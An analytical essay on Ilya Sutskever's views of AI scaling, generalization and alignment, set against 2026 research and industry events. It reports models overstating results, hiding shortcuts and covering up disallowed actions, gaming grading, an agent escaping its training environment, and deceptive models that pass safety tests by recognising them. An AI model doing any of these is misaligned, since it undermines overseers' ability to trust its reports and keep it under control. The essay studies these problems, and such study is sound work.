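Patel interviewed Sutskever again in November 2025, when Sutskever was running SSI. Sutskever divided the recent history of AI into an age of research, from roughly 2012 to 2020, when people tried many ideas to see what worked, and an age of scaling, from roughly 2020 to 2025, when they put more data and computing power into larger networks. He said companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk way to invest. But the scale had become so large that he doubted another hundredfold increase would transform everything, and the text available for pretraining was finite. He concluded that the field was returning to research, "just with big computers".

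He was also puzzled that models did so well on difficult tests while their economic impact was "dramatically behind". He said that a model asked to fix a bug might introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second. He suggested that RL might make models too single-minded. He also suspected that, when choosing what to use for RL, developers were taking inspiration from the tests they wanted their models to do well on.

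Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever said that today's models resemble the first student, but with even more practice, so it is unsurprising that their skill doesn't carry over to other work.

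Sutskever considered the fundamental problem to be that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, though he conceded that evolution may have helped by giving people excellent vision. But people also learn mathematics and programming from far fewer examples than models need, and these skills are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He inferred that people have a better way of learning. A critic could object that a student who learns to program in 100 hours draws on two decades of other learning. Sutskever's answer was that even a 15-year-old has seen only a tiny fraction of the data used in pretraining, and still avoids mistakes that models make.

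Sutskever thought part of the explanation might be a value function, which estimates how well things are going before the final result is known. For example, a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, and a learner driver can feel unsteady without having an accident. He suggested that emotions partly serve this purpose in people, and recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions to brain damage and then took hours to choose his socks, though a single half-remembered case is weak evidence. He said that a value function would only make RL more efficient, and he would not discuss his ideas about the deeper problem of generalization.

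Asked when a system might learn as well as a person and then become superhuman, Sutskever said "5 to 20" years, or between late 2030 and late 2045. He had refused to give a date for AGI in 2023, and this forecast was for something slightly different. He now argued that even a person is not an AGI, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and learn on the job. The system he had in mind would be like a brilliant 15-year-old, eager to be trained as a programmer or a doctor.

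Sutskever expected existing methods to "go some distance and then peter out". He immediately added that they would keep improving but would not be "it", and later said that companies using them could still earn enormous revenue. After many people took him to mean that scaling was finished, he wrote on X that it would continue to bring improvements but something important would still be missing. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) describes the post as walking back his comments, but he had said nearly the same thing in the interview.

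### What changed between the interviews

Sutskever already held much of the supposedly new position in 2023. He told Patel that the data would run out one day and that developers would need other ways to improve their models. He expected a different paradigm to follow, and thought a few more breakthroughs were quite likely, though they would seem obvious in hindsight. In December 2024, in a talk at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, he made the point about data more forcefully, comparing data to fossil fuel because there is only one internet. He said that pretraining as the field knew it would end.

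In the 2023 interview, Sutskever said that having new ideas was a modest part of his work and that understanding results mattered more. He described his work on AlexNet as "a new understanding of very old things". He also called good ideas the bottleneck in AI research. In 2025 he complained that there were more companies than ideas. The contrast between the two interviews looks sharper than it was because Patel's page for the 2023 interview titles one chapter "New ideas are overrated", which Sutskever did not say.

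Sutskever had changed his mind about how much was still unknown. In 2023 he thought the next paradigm would probably combine existing ideas, and that models needed "some more work" to become reliable. By 2025 he said that nobody knew how to build the system that mattered, and that a lot depended on understanding "reliable generalization". He had once said that AI might disappoint if reliability proved harder than expected, and he now seemed to think it had.

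He was also less sure of an old argument for large networks. At NeurIPS he recalled his earlier reasoning that a ten-layer network should be able to do anything a person can do in a tenth of a second, because a brain has time for only a few steps. The argument assumes that artificial and biological neurons do comparable work. In 2025 he said that human neurons may do more computation than people think, and he named this as a possible obstacle.

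Sutskever had also changed employers. In 2023 he worked for the company that had gained most from scaling. By 2025 he ran one with far less money, whose prospects depended on research mattering more than scaling. He may still be right, but his interest in that outcome is a reason to look for other evidence.

### The age of research in 2026

AI progress did not slow down in the following year. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its main finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent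 a further increase. Outsiders cannot check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

OpenAI's loss figures show that pretraining progress also sped up, which counts against the view that the method was nearly exhausted. But scaling up the old recipe should have brought diminishing returns. If OpenAI found a better recipe, that would support Sutskever's claim that research had become the way forward. He had mentioned "souped-up pre-training" as a possible next step.

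The best evidence for Sutskever's view of generalization comes from research tasks. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

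Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Computers can't check the answers to tasks like these, so RL is harder to apply to them. One would expect these results if models had practised checkable problems extensively and carried over only some of the skill to other tasks.

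Patel suggested in 2025 that developers might get around poor generalization by adding kinds of practice until they had covered most valuable work. If that works, poor generalization will make AI expensive to train but won't much limit what it can do. The approach is least likely to work in research, where each new problem is one that nobody has practised. But the mathematical proofs of 2026 were also original research, so the difficulty of judging answers that no one can check quickly may limit AI more than novelty does.

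None of these tests directly measures the ability to learn an unfamiliar job from as little experience as a person needs, which Sutskever said was missing. His prediction that existing methods will keep improving but lack "something important" is also very hard to refute, because almost any remaining weakness could count as that "something".

### SSI's turn to scaling

In July 2026 SSI made a deal with Nvidia to use its Vera Rubin chips, which would give SSI about ten times as much computing power. "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," Sutskever told Bloomberg, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). Nvidia also invested in SSI (about $5 billion, according to Globes) and said it had seen SSI's secret research and that the company had reached significant milestones. Nvidia is both an investor and a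 supplier, so its praise is weak evidence. SSI had not yet released a notable model or research paper.

The deal fits what Sutskever said in 2025. He argued that testing a new idea does not take the largest computers, and pointed out that AlexNet used two GPUs and the original transformer experiments no more than 64. But he accepted that building the best system takes much more. When Patel asked how SSI would recognise the next transformer without the computing power to try its ideas at scale, Sutskever said SSI had enough to convince itself and everyone else. By July 2026 SSI evidently thought it had an idea that justified using the larger computer, though outsiders had no way to judge the idea.

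On 26 August Globes reported that Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides had invested in SSI, expected the company to launch its first model by early the following week. The article also reported speculation that the model could keep learning after training by updating its weights while reading a document. That would be close to the learner Sutskever had described to Patel, but SSI had confirmed none of this. It is unclear whether SSI launched the model by Baker's date. In early December the strongest public models still came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

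## What Sutskever said about the difficulty of alignment

A misaligned model may succeed at something its user does not want, rather than just failing at the task as an unreliable model does, and it becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. Late in the 2023 interview, Patel asked Sutskever how hard alignment would be. Sutskever said the field had a "pretty good set of ideas" for models at the level of that time, but he would not underestimate the difficulty of aligning models that are smarter than people and "capable of misrepresenting their intentions".

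Those two properties cause different problems. Supervisors may be unable to judge the work of a model smarter than they are, even if the model is perfectly honest. If a model misrepresents its intentions, it makes the supervisors' evidence unreliable, even on work they could easily judge.

Suppose a model with good aims always passes a certain safety test, while a model with bad aims that it can't hide passes once in 100 attempts. A pass is then 100 times as likely from a model with good aims. But if a model with bad aims can recognise the test and behave well until it is over, it will also pass every time. Developers then can't use a pass to distinguish it from a model with good aims, even if they run more tests of the same kind.

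### A programme of partial checks

Sutskever thought a mathematical definition of alignment was unlikely. He expected several definitions, each covering a different aspect, which together would give developers assurance. Developers would look at how a model behaves in ordinary tests, spend a lot of computing power searching for situations in which it departs from what they had tried to teach it, and use another neural network to examine how it works on the inside.

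These are ways of gathering evidence, but none of them defines what an aligned model is. When Patel asked what result should win a billion-dollar alignment prize, Sutskever said he had been thinking about the question but had no criterion. He suggested waiting perhaps five years and then rewarding whatever had turned out to be the main result. That may be a sensible way to reward research, but a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know sooner whether its tests are any good.

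Sutskever called the field's understanding of its models "quite rudimentary" and said there was no guarantee that the methods of 2023 would work on far more powerful models. He expected researchers to succeed eventually by using a small, well-understood network to study a large network that nobody understands.

Patel asked how sure a developer must be before releasing a model, 95 per cent or 100. Sutskever said that the more capable the model is, the more confident the developer must be. If a failure would do 100 times as much damage, its probability has to be 100 times lower for the risk to stay the same. However, the models that require the most confidence are also the most able to fool their testers. A developer could reach a point where no available evidence would justify a release, and Sutskever did not say what should happen then.

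He also wanted alignment to improve faster than capability, which is reasonable, but nobody has a scale for comparing the two. He hoped AI would eventually do almost all of the teaching, but if the AI teachers have flaws, the people doing the very small remaining share have to notice them, or each generation of models may pass its flaws on to the next.

### Whether the checks fail together

Sutskever said that each of these approaches reduces the probability of misalignment. How much they reduce it in combination depends on whether they fail for unrelated reasons. If three checks each miss 10 per cent of misaligned models, and their failures are independent, all three will miss only

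0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1 per cent. Now suppose that 5 per cent of misaligned models can fool every check, and that the failures are independent for the rest. Each check could still miss 10 per cent when tested alone, but the three together would miss about 5 per cent, which is 50 times as many. Testing the checks one at a time would not reveal the difference.

Different checks on a model could fail together, and two likely causes are that the model can detect when it is being tested and the way it is trained. If developers retrain a model whenever their search turns up bad behaviour, they remove the behaviour that the search can find and may leave the rest. Inspecting the network's internals is the best candidate for an independent check, because a deceptive model has to represent the deception somewhere. If that inspection works, it is a good reason to combine methods, as Sutskever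 insists.

### Whether a weaker checker can judge a stronger system

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, as with the prime factors of a large number, but plenty of work has no easy check. If a superhuman model wrote a million lines of complicated code, its users could run the code and still not know whether it was safe.

In July 2023 Sutskever and Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, announced a new team in *Introducing Superalignment*. They gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning AI much smarter than people, and OpenAI promised the effort 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then run it on a vast scale to align more powerful systems step by step.

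Much of the method came from the programme Sutskever had sketched for Patel, in which AI would help people evaluate other AI, and automated searches would look for bad behaviour and for problems inside the network. The plan added a test in which researchers would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether the checks caught them. This would let them measure whether several checks miss the same models, at least for the kinds of misalignment they know how to create. In a footnote, Leike and Sutskever conceded that the plan could also fail if models learned to detect and undermine supervision during training.

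The team's best-known experiment followed in December. Nobody could yet study people supervising a superhuman model, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put a weak model in the place of the people. Sutskever was one of the authors. The experiment had three steps:

1. Train a small model on the correct answers to a task, then have it label new examples. Some of its labels are wrong.
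2. Train a much larger base model on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on the correct answers, to find out how well it can do.

The researchers then calculated the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

W is the weak supervisor's accuracy, S is the large model's accuracy after learning from the weak supervisor, and C is the large model's accuracy after learning from correct answers. If these are 60, 70 and 80 per cent, the PGR is 10/20, or 50 per cent. A PGR of zero means the large model did no better than its supervisor.

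The large model nearly always did better than its supervisor, although it could have learned to copy the supervisor's mistakes. The researchers think pretraining had already taught the model most of what it needed, so the labels only had to indicate which task to do.

The gain varied greatly. On 22 language tasks, the largest models often recovered more than half of the gap. With the weakest supervisor they recovered about 25 per cent, which rose to nearly 80 per cent when the researchers also rewarded the large model for being confident in its own answers, even when those contradicted the labels. On chess puzzles, the large model could recover more than 40 per cent of the gap when the two models were close in size, but almost none with the weakest supervisors. Training a series of progressively larger models between the two improved the chess results.

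The third task was to predict which of two ChatGPT replies people would prefer. The scoring model in RLHF does the same job, so this task was the closest of the three to real alignment work, and it gave the worst results. The PGR was usually about 10 per cent and almost never above 20. Further training on the text of the replies, without the preferences, raised it by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Moving up through intermediate models, which is close to how the Superalignment team hoped to reach superintelligence, did not help. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

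They also gave two reasons why even these results may be too optimistic. First, the large models had probably already been trained on examples of people doing many of the tasks well, whereas no text shows superhuman work. Second, future models will be very good at predicting what people say, which makes it easy for them to copy their human supervisors' mistakes. The second reason is awkward for Sutskever because his case that next-token prediction could surpass people rests on models that represent people extremely well, and those models could most easily tell people what they expect to hear.

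The experiment also did not test for deception, the danger Sutskever had singled out in March. The weak supervisors made honest mistakes, and the researchers did not train any of the large models to deceive. Computing the PGR requires the correct answers, which people supervising a superhuman model would often lack.

Later work has made the method better understood but has not removed its limits. The research group EleutherAI tried several ways to improve on the original results, and only the reward for confidence showed possible signs of a consistent gain. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives mathematical bounds that trace the main limits to the quality of the weak supervisor and to the training objective. It also warns against training the strong model for too long, because the model then learns the supervisor's mistakes, as Burns and colleagues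 had observed.

Sutskever had told Patel that academics could contribute to alignment, and OpenAI set up a $10 million grants programme for them and other outside researchers. Burns, Leike and colleagues announced the programme with the results. The team lasted less than a year, and OpenAI disbanded it after Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that the company had never provided the computing power it promised.

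### The checks in 2026

Sutskever's small, well-understood network is still a long way off. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain fully how models work. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, it has now turned to safety work that can be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

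One part of Sutskever's idea has been more successful. Anthropic trained its model Claude to translate its own internal activity into readable text, and the company uses monitors built on such tools. But the translator is another large network that nobody fully understands, so someone has to check its translations too. Lindsey's team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary defence.

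The need for them is growing because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. The models of 2023 had to write it out to reason well, so supervisors could read it. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Misrepresentation is also no longer hypothetical, since Claude and other systems have tried to cover up disallowed actions.

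Google reported an unusually clear example of how training can make a check unreliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Counting only the admitted shortcuts would have greatly overstated how well the penalty worked. Google gives this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Google also reports that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, though it occasionally tried to game its grading during training.

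### What Sutskever added in 2025

In November 2025, Sutskever connected alignment with his view that models generalize worse than people. He told Patel that a model's abilities to learn human values and to pursue them are both fragile, and asked whether these were cases of "unreliable generalization". On this view, a model can learn to behave well in training and then misapply what it learned in a new situation, without intending to deceive. Better generalization would help with that, but it would not by itself ensure that developers had taught the right values, and it could also make a model more competent at pursuing bad aims.

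Sutskever saw some encouragement in human beings. Evolution made people care about their social standing, although no sense organ detects it and the brain has to work it out from many clues. He could not explain how evolution did this. He had wondered whether it picked out a location in the brain, but rejected the idea because people who lose half their brain in childhood still develop all the usual regions in the other half. The human example therefore suggests that a learning system can reliably acquire a complicated aim, but it doesn't show how developers could produce one. He also noted that hunger guides people badly where food is plentiful.

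Sutskever said that over the previous year he had come to put more weight on releasing AI gradually and in advance. SSI had planned to build superintelligence without selling weaker products first. He still saw merit in avoiding the commercial race, but thought that people, including most AI researchers, can't really imagine powerful AI until they see it. Patel added that aeroplanes and Linux became safer because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them. This works for failures that people notice and survive, but offers less protection against a model that behaves well until it has enough power to stop doing so.

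Sutskever proposed building AI that cares about sentient life. He thought this might be easier than building AI that cares only about people, because the AI would itself be sentient, and because people seem to empathize by modeling others with the same brain circuits they use to model themselves. Both reasons are speculative, and human empathy for animals, which he gave as an example, has not stopped people from farming them. Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, perhaps trillions of them, so this would be a strange aim for anyone who wanted people to stay in control. Sutskever accepted that it might not be the best criterion, but wanted it on a short list of ideas for companies to consider.

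He also thought capping the power of the strongest systems would help, but did not know how to do it. His concern was that a powerful enough AI might produce bad results by pursuing even a sensible aim too single-mindedly. He predicted that companies would become "much more paranoid" once AI began to feel powerful to the people building it, and that fierce competitors would work together on safety. He expected governments and the public to want to act as well.

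A year later, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed something close to his cap. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they called on AI companies to agree to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped its closed training environment.

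They suggested perplexity as the common measure. Perplexity alone is a doubtful choice, since models with nearly equal loss have differed greatly in ability. They also wanted the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is closer to Sutskever's concern, and Lindsey expects such monitoring to get harder. They did not say where that limit should be, who would enforce it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

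On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company, without waiting for an agreement, had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. The delay fits Sutskever's forecast of greater caution, but its effect may be small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.
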